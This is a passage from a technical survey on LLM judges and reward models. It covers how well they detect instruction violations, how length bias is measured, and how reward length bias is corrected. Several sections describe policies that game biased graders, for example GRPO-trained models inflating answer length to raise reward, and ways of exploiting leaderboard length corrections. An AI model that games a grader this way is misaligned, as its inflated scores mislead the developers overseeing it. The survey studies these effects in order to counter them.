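| GPT-5-mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
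| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.359 | 0.397 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.189 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | none | none | 0.133 | none | 0.153 |

Ignoring ties, Gemini-3-Pro's score of 0.609 means it puts about 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 88% for people. The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores 0.133, or about 57% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. One would expect this from a model that has no separate place to record a broken rule.

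The weaker judges mostly fail by approving too much. Qwen-3-8B has an F1 of 0.848 on met constraints but 0.282 on violations. People marked 74.6% of the constraints as met, so a judge that approved everything would have a pooled F1 of about 0.85 on met constraints. The comparison is rough because the benchmark computes F1 for each example before averaging, but it suggests that a small judge's approval is weak evidence that a constraint was met.

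On average, judges do better with a checklist than when they compare whole responses. But the last two columns of the table show that strong judges don't benefit from a checklist on single messages. Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 do slightly better without one, and GPT-5-mini does equally well either way. The gap for these models comes from conversations and system prompts, where the judge first has to work out which constraints still apply.

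Some of the disagreement between graders and labels is also about whose instructions count. About a fifth of the system-prompt cases are of a kind where the system prompt and the user often contradict each other, for example by asking for three bullet points and five. The labels favor the response that follows the system prompt, but most graders prefer the one that follows the user. On these cases, 14 of the 16 graders tested have a negative tau, which is worse than guessing. This matters for a company that puts a length limit in its system prompt, but not for someone who writes "at most 120 words" in a single message.

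### What makes violations harder to notice

Judges do best on numerical and format constraints, which have explicit standards. They do worst on style and on "situation" constraints, such as playing a role or writing for a particular setting, and they also fall furthest behind people on these. In the sky request, the hard part to check is therefore whether the text suits a ten-year-old. Judges also have more trouble with constraints that depend on one another, such as a series of steps with separate rules or a rule that applies only under some condition.

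Judging also gets harder with more constraints and in conversations of four turns or more. Responses from stronger models are harder to rank, probably because they are better and differ less from one another. A judge that was adequate for a developer's model last year may therefore miss the rarer and subtler violations by this year's model.

Judges do better when they reason before giving a verdict. Without reasoning, GLM-4.6's tau on the checklist task falls from 0.422 to 0.284 and Qwen-3-32B's from 0.285 to 0.253. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge helps less. Five votes raise GLM-4.6's tau to 0.484 but Qwen-3-32B's only to 0.296, and neither improves beyond seven votes. Voting can cancel a judge's random slips, but it can't help with a violation that the judge overlooks nearly every time.

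Newer models do better. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a tau of 0.411 for Qwen3.5-27B on the whole-response task, about three times that of the older and slightly larger Qwen-3-32B. When the model was also given a written procedure and a library of checklists, rules and checking programs that it could open when needed, its tau rose to 0.524, just above Gemini-3-Flash's. These graders all date from 2025 or the first half of 2026, so the best current models have probably closed some of the remaining gap with people.

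### Earlier tests and their limits

Four earlier tests measure similar things in simpler ways. Wen and colleagues measured the scores in the table, but they report none for PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations).

| Test | Requests | Who or what decided the right answer | Judge's task | Gemini-3-Flash | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | people | pick one of two | 88.7% | 88.1% |
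| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 160 | program | pick one of four | 79.4% | 64.4% |
| PPE, instruction-following part | 512 | program | pick one of two or more | none | none |
| IFBench of Peng and colleagues | 444 | GPT-4o | pick one of two | 80.2% | 62.8% |

LLMBar tests whether a judge picks the response that follows the instruction when the other has misleading surface appeal. The table shows scores for its adversarial part, which focuses on such cases. *VERA* (2026), a study of judges that adapt as they go, reports that GPT-4 scored 73.1% on this part with a plain prompt and 82.8% with added rules, criteria and a reference answer. Several newer models score close to 88%, so the test no longer separates good judges from one another. It also separates them poorly from reward models, since Skywork-Reward-V2 nearly matches Gemini-3-Flash on LLMBar but is close to guessing on IF-RewardBench.

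One likely reason is the kind of mistake involved. For another part of its benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) borrows LLMBar's method, in which a language model alters the request slightly and the answer to the altered request is used as the wrong response. Such an answer tends to be off topic. A response about why the sky is red is much easier to reject than one that explains the right thing but exceeds the length limit at 130 words.

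The precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2 tests whether a grader notices when a response violates a constraint. Malik and colleagues added a checkable constraint, such as answering without the letter u, to each of 160 requests. They took the constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, which tests models that write responses. Peng and colleagues' IFBench is an unrelated benchmark that tests graders. Each item has one response that meets the constraint and three that don't, so random guessing would score 25%. In 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored highest at 66.3%, compared with 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41.9% for Claude Opus 4.

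Results on this part depend heavily on the judging procedure. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges rate each response separately from 1 to 10, with reasoning switched off, and counted ties as wrong. GPT-5.4 got 34.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 38.1%, not far above guessing. When the researchers averaged eight ratings per response and added one sentence asking the judge to check every explicit constraint, the scores rose to 48.8% and 59.6%. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 68.1% under the same conditions. With 159 items, each GPT score has a margin of error of about eight points. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 79.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, because Wen and colleagues left reasoning on and used a different procedure.

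PPE and Peng's IFBench cover more requests than the other two tests, but no person checked the labels. PPE uses constraints that a program can verify, with 32 responses to each request. Its labels are therefore easy to produce, but it tests judges on checks that a developer should give to a program anyway. In Peng's IFBench, GPT-4o made the pairs, so a judge that misses the same things as GPT-4o can score well by agreeing with its mistakes. Wen and colleagues also criticize RewardBench 2 for lacking human checks. That seems too harsh, because Malik and colleagues checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the preferred response worse.

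Labels from programs need testing too. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined responses that had narrowly failed a program's check, and the researchers confirmed each suspected error themselves. One bug made the program read the first answer marker in a response instead of the last, so if a model had quoted the instructions before answering, the program graded the quotation. The bug affected more than 7,500 scored rows.

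Saturation makes a test less useful even when its labels are right. On the original RewardBench, the top seven of 20 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) have kappas within 2.7 points of one another, so choosing among them by those scores would be close to choosing at random. On the harder JudgeBench, the spread across all judges is about 60 points.

### What the judge has to see

A judge can't detect a broken length limit if its prompt doesn't include the limit. Judge prompts usually contain the user's message and the answer but leave out the system prompt, where a company may have put its limit. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured what happens when a model revises its answers based on feedback from such a judge.

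In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported what was wrong with each of 1,080 responses to requests from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The model that wrote each response then revised it, and IFEval's program counted how many constraints it met before and after. The responses met 84% of constraints before revision, but only 70% after advice from a judge given only the response. They met 87% when the model was simply told to revise, 88% after advice from a judge given the full request, and 90% when the model received the program's list of actual failures.

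The uninformed judge made responses worse by reporting violations that weren't there. After reading its reports, the model fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, whereas it fixed 98 and broke 56 when it was simply told to revise. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 while editing something else. For the sky request, a judge that didn't know the limit might tell the model that Response C needs more detail, and the model would add a sentence and exceed 120 words.

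A judge that sees neither the request nor the constraints is an extreme case, so Kumar and colleagues also tried a more realistic one. They had another model rewrite 300 of the requests without any requirement on format, length, letter case, keywords or structure, and showed the judge the result. The pass rate fell by 8.0 points, to 13.9 points below what the bare instruction to revise achieved. Two repetitions gave falls of 8.0 and 8.4 points. The experiment was added after the planned ones and covers one benchmark and one fairly old judge, but the repetitions make chance an unlikely explanation, and the mechanism is plausible for any judge that must guess what the user wanted.

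A judge that sees the limit may still wrongly flag constraints that the response meets. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 55.3% of met constraints when the prompt asked whether the response was good, and 40.5% when it asked whether the response satisfied every constraint. The second prompt did not lead to better revised responses, but its lower rate of false alarms is another reason to put the constraints in the question itself.

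Giving a judge a sample answer can make it less accurate. On news summaries, a judge that saw the original article reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding a good human summary lowered this to 0.618, apparently because the judge then objected to correct sentences that the human summary left out. A sample answer did help on questions with a single right answer. The sky can be explained in many acceptable ways, so a judge of the sky request should see the full request and a word count from a program, but probably not a sample answer.

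### A checklist or one overall verdict

A checklist is most useful when the judge is weak, when constraints are scattered over a system prompt and a conversation, or when somebody will act on the result. A developer who sees only a preference for C over B can't tell the reason for it, but could see from a list of verdicts that Response B lacks a closing question.

But people had corrected the checklists in IF-RewardBench, which isn't practical for a system handling live requests. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu et al., 2026) tested checklists that a model writes from the request alone. With its own lists, Qwen3-8B's average on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. In a sample of its failures, the most common faults were missing criteria (34%) and criteria that were irrelevant or too rigid (24%). On the precise-instruction part, however, scores rose. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 45.0% to 56.7%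 with its own lists, and Qwen3-8B from 30.0% to 41.1% with lists by DeepSeek. These gains were measured on about 60 requests, but their direction makes sense. A request with stated constraints already contains most of its checklist, whereas the model must find criteria for a safe or accurate answer outside the request.

A general procedure may help a grader more than a list of criteria. Yue and colleagues had an LLM write a reusable judging guide for each subject, tuned on 100 examples from the same benchmark. With its guide, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 76.1% on precise instructions. Chen and colleagues found that pasting extra criteria and rules into Qwen3.5-27B's prompt lowered its average over three benchmarks from 83.9 to 81.0, while letting the model look them up as needed raised it to 86.2. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports mixed results for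 long reports. A rubric raised Qwen3-Max's average rank correlation with the reference scores from 0.470 to 0.491, but on one task the correlation fell from 0.594 to 0.417.

An overall verdict can separate responses that a checklist leaves tied. Wen and colleagues had 15 judges pick the best of eight responses to 300 new instructions, and people measured the share of constraints that each chosen response met. GPT-5-mini's choices met 85.7% of constraints when it compared whole responses and 83.8% when it used a checklist. GLM-4.6's choices met 83.7% and 81.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's results were nearly the same with both methods. When responses tied for the top score, Wen and colleagues averaged their quality, so a lenient judge that gave full marks to five of the eight gained little from its checklist. Comparing whole responses takes more work, since eight responses make 28 pairs but need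 only eight checklists. The best and worst judges differed by only six points, much less than their tau scores would suggest.

For a request like the one about the sky, it makes sense to use the checklist to determine which responses pass, then choose among those by comparing whole responses. A reward model trained on general preferences should not be used to determine whether a response broke a rule.

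Whichever method a developer chooses, it needs a test on the developer's own requests. Estimating the share of violations a judge catches to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 human-labeled violations. If a quarter of the checks are violations, that means labeling about 400 checks, or 80 responses with five constraints each. The set should include many responses like A, which exceed the length limit but are better written than the ones that comply.

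## Measuring a grader's length bias

Response A runs seventy words over the limit and is also the best written of the three, so a developer whose grader keeps approving responses like it can't tell from those approvals whether the grader is rewarding length or quality. Several procedures try to separate the two, ranging from counting wins in old records to rewriting the responses. The easier procedures rule out fewer explanations.

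### How often the longer response wins

The easiest measurement needs only a record of past comparisons. The developer counts the pairs in which the grader preferred the longer response and divides by the number of pairs with a winner. A result of 50% would mean length made no difference, but an excellent grader might well score 60%, since longer responses are often more complete.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate answers about images, allows for this by splitting the pairs according to which answer is better:

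$$\text{LB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{longer is better}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shorter is better}}$$

Suppose the longer answer is better in 120 of 200 pairs, and the grader gets 108 of them right (90%). The shorter answer is better in the other 80, and the grader gets 56 right (70%). The length bias is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20. This grader chose the longer answer in 66% of all pairs (132), although the longer answer was better in only 60%. The formula depends on accurate labels. If the annotators who labeled the pairs favored long answers, a grader with the same preference would show no bias.

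School mathematics avoids this problem because its answers are objectively right or wrong. *One Bias After Another* used a language model to rewrite solutions at two to three times their length without changing the final answer. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Difference in points |
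|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa does no better than chance when the correct solution is the short one. The other four graders have the opposite bias and do worse when the correct solution is wordy, so a developer can't assume that a grader favors length. A flat penalty on long responses would make these four worse at this task.

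General-purpose judges have made the more familiar mistake of favoring long answers on similar material. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and Lee on questions whose answers appear in the text. As the judge, GPT-4 preferred long answers full of needless calculation even when they were wrong and the short answer was right.

### Correlation between score and length

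With a reward model, a developer can also calculate the correlation between score and word count. It matters whether the calculation pools responses to different requests or stays within one request. Suppose a reward model scores six responses:

| Request | Words | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 5, 10, 15 | 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 |
| Explain how a rainbow forms | 150, 200, 250 | 5.0, 4.8, 4.6 |

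Within each request, the correlation between length and score is −1, because every extra word lowers the score. Pooling all six responses gives +0.91, because the rainbow responses are longer and score higher. Scores can't be compared between the two requests, because adding a different constant to each request's scores would fit the preference data equally well. A developer should therefore sample many responses to each request, calculate the correlation within each request, and average the results.

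The within-request correlation still doesn't separate length from content, since the longest of sixteen explanations may also be the most complete. It can also miss a nonlinear preference, because a grader that scores 150-word responses much higher than both 50-word and 250-word ones could have a correlation of zero. And the correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how much each additional word raises it. The size of that increase matters when a longer response also breaks a rule.

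### Padding and truncation

A developer can hold quality steady by editing the responses. A padding test adds words without adding content and checks whether the grader prefers the padded version. A truncation test removes content and checks whether the grader scores the response lower. The tests work best together because a grader that favors short text would pass the padding test but fail the truncation test by preferring the incomplete answer.

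Hu and colleagues tested the crudest kind of padding, repetition, by having GPT-4 compare its own answers with versions that contained the same text three times. The tripled answers won less than half the time, so GPT-4 wasn't just rewarding word count. Real padding is subtler and includes restatements and remarks that sound useful.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on padding of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers averaging 64 words and expanded versions averaging 178, with more elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. A judge that picks the longer response 30 times, picks the shorter one 10 times and declares 10 ties scores +0.40. Soumik also tested truncation by cutting 25 full answers averaging 485 words to about 40% of their length, always at the end of a sentence.

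Good padding is hard to make, and in 16 of the 50 pairs the response meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and treated whichever response was longer as the long one, so in about a third of the test a vote for the longer response was a vote for the original, not for filler. An earlier version of the analysis also exaggerated the bias because it credited verdicts to a response's position instead of its length.

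Padding often adds headings and lists, which can also affect a grader's preference. When Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and with Markdown formatting, four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A padded response should therefore have the same layout as the original, or the test may measure a preference for formatting rather than length.

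When a request has a length limit, the padding test should also vary the limit. Response C has 118 words, so adding one empty sentence takes it over the 120-word limit. A developer can have a grader compare C with padded C under the 120-word limit, with no limit, and under a 200-word limit. C should win the first comparison, and the other two should be close to ties. A grader that picks C all three times favors shorter responses regardless of the limit, so its correct choice in the first comparison doesn't show that it used the limit. A developer can also test a reward model with the request left blank, so that any remaining preference for length can't depend on what the user asked.

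### Regression and the length-controlled win rate

Rewriting responses is impractical for a public leaderboard that has already collected thousands of verdicts. Statisticians usually use a regression instead to estimate how much length contributed to the verdicts, then subtract that part.

The best-known example is the length-controlled win rate of AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval compares each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and an LLM judge estimates the probability that the model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the verdicts:

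$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function that turns a difference in score into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The first term is the difference in strength between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second is the effect of length, where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference in length, and $\phi$ is how much length helps this model. The function tanh flattens out, so the five-hundredth extra word counts for much less than the fiftieth. The last term allows for instructions $x$ on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. The length-controlled win rate leaves out the second term:

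$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)\right]$$

Leaving out the last term, suppose a model's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's, $\phi$ is 1.0, and its responses are one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the sum is 0.36 and the model wins 59% of comparisons. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate falls to 40%, so the model's apparent advantage came from its longer responses.

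The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). Models with short answers gained most. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places.

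A developer could exploit the regression by cutting off a model's answers to only the questions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to short length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues closed this loophole by adding a small penalty on large values of $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model's weakness before attributing them to length.

A more basic objection is that the length-controlled win rate ignores the length the user wanted. It estimates the result at the baseline's length, which may not be the right length for the request. To measure how much models overwrite, Borisov and colleagues instead wrote the shortest adequate answer to each of 304 simple requests and counted only the characters beyond that length. They removed or revised requests on which reviewers couldn't agree on such an answer, so their method would probably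 exclude most requests for an explanation. In the sky request, though, the user supplied the reference length, and the length-controlled win rate discards it. It would score a model that always wrote 190 words and one that always wrote 118 as if both had written as much as the baseline, so correcting for length would also hide the broken limit.

Hu and colleagues also compared the metric with human verdicts. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions under different prompts, then had both people and a GPT-4 judge compare each set of answers with the baseline's.

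| Prompt for the answers | Win rate, people | Win rate, judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected rate is within about five points of the human rate each time, while the corrected one is off by 7 to 24 points. This is consistent with the result on Chatbot Arena. Models differ in how much they pad, so a correction can rank them better and still be wrong about how people would receive a particular set of answers. People in this study disliked the short answers, and the correction removed that dislike as though it were an error, so the length-controlled rate isn't a prediction of human choices.

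Hu and colleagues instead match the lengths of the responses they compare. They had GPT-4 write five sets of reference answers, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compared each response with a reference from its own band. The judge's win rates then came within about one point of the human ones. Part of this agreement comes from the matching itself, which removes the length difference that people and the judge could weigh differently.

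### What people prefer

Judges are usually compared against people's verdicts, but people have a length preference too. The original version of AlpacaEval did not correct for length, partly because its developers had found similar biases in people. The bias became a problem later, when models gained rank on the leaderboard by exploiting it.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers rate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Ratings rose with length until the text became repetitive, and then fell. The researchers didn't edit the responses to change their length, so the pattern may partly reflect quality. For example, annotators reported more factual errors in short responses, which could explain some of the low ratings.

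Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, collected 21,690 pairs of responses in ten Indian languages and had three people and GPT-4 judge each pair. When the responses differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that very long responses often contained gibberish, since many of the models were weak in these languages.

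These are raw counts of wins, so they don't show how much of the preference for longer responses was due to their being better. But people and GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and GPT-4 was no worse than the people. None of these studies tested whether people overlook a length limit stated in the request.

### Conflicting results for LLM judges

Two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about length bias in LLM judges. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges, calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench. The correlation was between 0.0004 and 0.0103 for every judge, and the audit recommends that developers stop treating verbosity as a leading concern with standard prompts for comparing two responses. In Soumik's padding test, however, three judges clearly or probably preferred longer text. All five of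 Soumik's judges were also in the audit, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement.

| Judge | Correlation on MT-Bench | Padding bias, plain prompt | Padding bias, reasoning and rubric | Truncation accuracy, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
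| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

Some of this variation is due to chance. With 50 pairs, the padding score has a margin of error of up to about 0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore almost certainly prefer padded text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably does, but the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are indistinguishable from zero. The correlations have a standard error of about 0.02, so the differences among them aren't meaningful either.

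The designs also differ in how closely the two responses match in quality. In a padding test they are about equally good, so even a weak preference for length can decide the verdict. In MT-Bench one response is often plainly better. A judge that picks the padded response 70% of the time when nothing else differs has a score of +0.40. If quality alone would give the better response a 95% chance of winning, the same preference raises that chance to about 98% when the better response is longer and lowers it to about 89% when it is shorter. On such pairs, length changes only a few verdicts in a hundred.

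This dilution can't explain the whole gap. If the longer response were better in half of such pairs, it would win about 54% of the time, and the correlation would be near 0.09, far above anything in the audit. Something else must have pushed the correlations toward zero. MT-Bench mixes writing with mathematics and reasoning, and a judge that favors long essays but short proofs could show no overall correlation, much as the pooled figure for the two requests above did not show what happened within each. This is only a guess, but a developer can check it by calculating the correlation for each kind of request.

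The judge's instructions also affect its length bias. In Soumik's strongest setup, the judge reasons step by step, scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and sees each pair in both orders. All five judges preferred the longer response in this setup, including the two that had shown no such preference. Adding only step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26. A judge that must write about completeness and depth will look for them, and elaboration resembles both. The audit used a single prompt and suppressed reasoning in most of the models that normally reason, and one of its stated caveats is that other rubrics could change the result.

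The padding test is small, but it is better evidence of whether a judge rewards empty words because it varies little besides length. The audit is better evidence that length rarely decides ordinary comparisons between models. Soumik's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the audit's newest from early 2026, so a developer using a current model should rerun the padding test with the exact prompt the grader will use.

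### Is a preference for information a bias?

Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers win because they carry more "information mass", which would make much of the supposed bias a reasonable response to content. They measured information with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of a text one couldn't predict from the request. GPT-4's detailed answers had more of it than its ordinary answers and won more often, while its concise answers had less and lost. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, as the tripled answers had. Ten reward models all scored detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones.

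On this account, a judge that picks the fuller answer to an open question may not be biased. But the account doesn't explain why at least two judges preferred Soumik's expansions, which contained no new facts. A second explanation of the same fact may help some readers, but accepting that as a reason to prefer the longer answer would justify almost any padding.

A preference for more informative answers can also mislead a grader. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* separates pairs where the more informative answer is correct from pairs where it is wrong. The second kind made up 32% of the original data, and judges scored above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. The judges had done well largely because the more informative answer was usually right.

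A length limit deliberately creates the same kind of misleading pair. Response A says more than Response C, so a grader that prefers A for that reason has judged the content correctly but ignored the request. The limit means the user would rather do without the extra content. A grader that does well on the padding test can still choose A, because A's extra words aren't filler.

### How many extra words make up for a violation

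The following example is illustrative, with numbers chosen to be plausible rather than measured on any one grader. Suppose a grader's preference between A and C follows a logistic model with a length term:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = a\,(\text{len}_A - \text{len}_C) - d\,(n_A - n_C) + w$$

Here $a$ is the value of one extra word, $n$ is the number of violated constraints, $d$ is the penalty for each violation, and $w$ is the value of A's better writing. It takes $d/a$ extra words to offset one violation.

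The comparisons by Watts and colleagues give a rough value for $a$. A 60% chance of choosing the longer response is 0.41 in log-odds, or about 0.006 per word over 70 words. For $d$, the table uses graders that pick the compliant response 57%, 70% or 80% of the time when the two responses are equally long and equally well written. The lowest and highest figures are roughly the shares of pairs that Skywork-Reward-V2 and Gemini-3-Pro, respectively, ranked correctly on IF-RewardBench. The last column sets $w$ at 0.5, so the grader would choose A 62% of the time if only the writing differed.

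| Picks the compliant response, all else equal | $d$ | Extra words that offset one violation | Prefers A to C, equal writing | Prefers A to C, A better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.28 | 47 | 54% | 66% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 141 | 40% | 52% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 231 | 28% | 39% |

A is 72 words longer than C and violates one constraint that C meets. For the weakest grader, 47 extra words are enough to offset the violation, so A scores higher even before accounting for writing quality. For the middle grader, C scores higher on length and compliance combined, but A's better writing puts it slightly ahead overall. Only the strongest grader usually chooses C, and it still wrongly picks A about two times in five.

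In this model, the words that break a length limit also earn credit. For the middle grader, a response of exactly 120 words ties with one of 261 words, and both beat one of 130 words. A policy trained against this grader would do best by either obeying the limit or ignoring it completely, and worst by exceeding it slightly.

A straight line probably overstates the effect of length for long responses, since that effect levels off. If extra words stopped adding value after the first 100, length could never add more than 0.6, so no amount of text would offset a violation that subtracts 0.85. Results would not change for responses as close in length as A and C.

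The length-controlled win rate removes the length term by setting $a$ to zero. The middle grader's chance of preferring A then falls from 52% to 41%, so its verdict changes. The weakest grader's chance falls from 66% to 55%, and it still prefers A because it penalizes the violation less than it values A's writing.

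## Correcting length bias in the reward

A grader's bias toward longer text does more harm in training than in evaluation, because a policy can change its writing to suit the grader. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, by ordinary GRPO with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. Its average answer on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. A run with a length correction scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the higher score didn't require longer answers. When they trained the smaller Qwen3-4B by ordinary GRPO, its AlpacaEval answers became 2.7 times as long and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

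Singhal and colleagues had already found in *A Long Way to Go* (2024) that longer responses are overrepresented among the "chosen" ones in preference data, and that training on such data lengthens a model's answers and can inflate its benchmark scores. Developers have since tried to correct the reward at almost every stage, from the preference data to the final score.

### Charging for each token

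The simplest correction subtracts a fixed price $\lambda$ for every token of the response:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \text{len}(y)$$

If the reward model in effect adds 0.01 per token, a penalty of 0.01 per token cancels the bias. But the penalty also lets the policy raise its reward by writing less, without doing the task. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty is 0.0005 per token. A correct answer of 2,500 tokens then scores −0.25, while a wrong answer of ten tokens scores higher, at −0.005. GRPO makes this worse because, even if every response in a group is wrong, the penalty makes the shortest one more likely. Li and colleagues tried several penalties, and each time the policy quickly learned to write less while its task reward got worse.

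Some developers penalize length only in correct answers, which removes the incentive to give short wrong ones. But this doesn't work for responses that can't be marked simply right or wrong, such as an explanation of the sky. Others penalize only answers longer than a fixed cap. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, a reasoning model scored 41.0 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, after ordinary GRPO, but only 32.5 after training with a cap of 4,000 tokens. A single cap can't allow for hard problems needing more tokens than easy ones.

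DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a charge, so Park, Rafailov and colleagues put one into the loss in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). If $r$ is the implicit reward that DPO calculates from the policy's probabilities, the predicted chance that the annotator chose $y_w$ over $y_l$ becomes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) + \alpha\,(\text{len}(y_w) - \text{len}(y_l))\big)$$

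Suppose the two responses start with equal scores and $\alpha$ is 0.005. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the length term alone predicts the choice with probability 62%, so the loss is 0.47 and the policy learns less from the pair. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the probability is 38%, the loss is 0.97, and the training step is larger. Ideally, training produces the same policy as subtracting $\alpha$ per token from the reward would.

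The results in practice are less clear. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the length term lowered the win rate on a summarization task from about 56% to about 45% at one setting. Park, Rafailov and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each setting had only one training run, so either position is hard to defend. In 11 of 12 settings with the length term, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward across the trained model's own answers.

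### Separating length from quality

Instead of correcting the score afterwards, a developer can try to keep length out of it. Shen and colleagues did this in *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) with a "product of experts". They trained the main reward model alongside a much smaller one meant to absorb the length bias. The two models' score differences are added to predict the annotator's choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) + (\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

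Here $q$ is the main model's score and $\ell$ is the small model's. If length is enough to explain a preference, the small model can account for it, so training pushes the main model less strongly to learn it. Shen and colleagues then discarded the small model and trained a policy against $q$ alone with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Human judges preferred this policy to one trained on an ordinary reward model about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

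ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does something similar with a single model that has two output layers, one for quality and one for length. Training pushes the quality score's correlation with token count toward zero and raises the length score's correlation with it. The developer then discards the length score.

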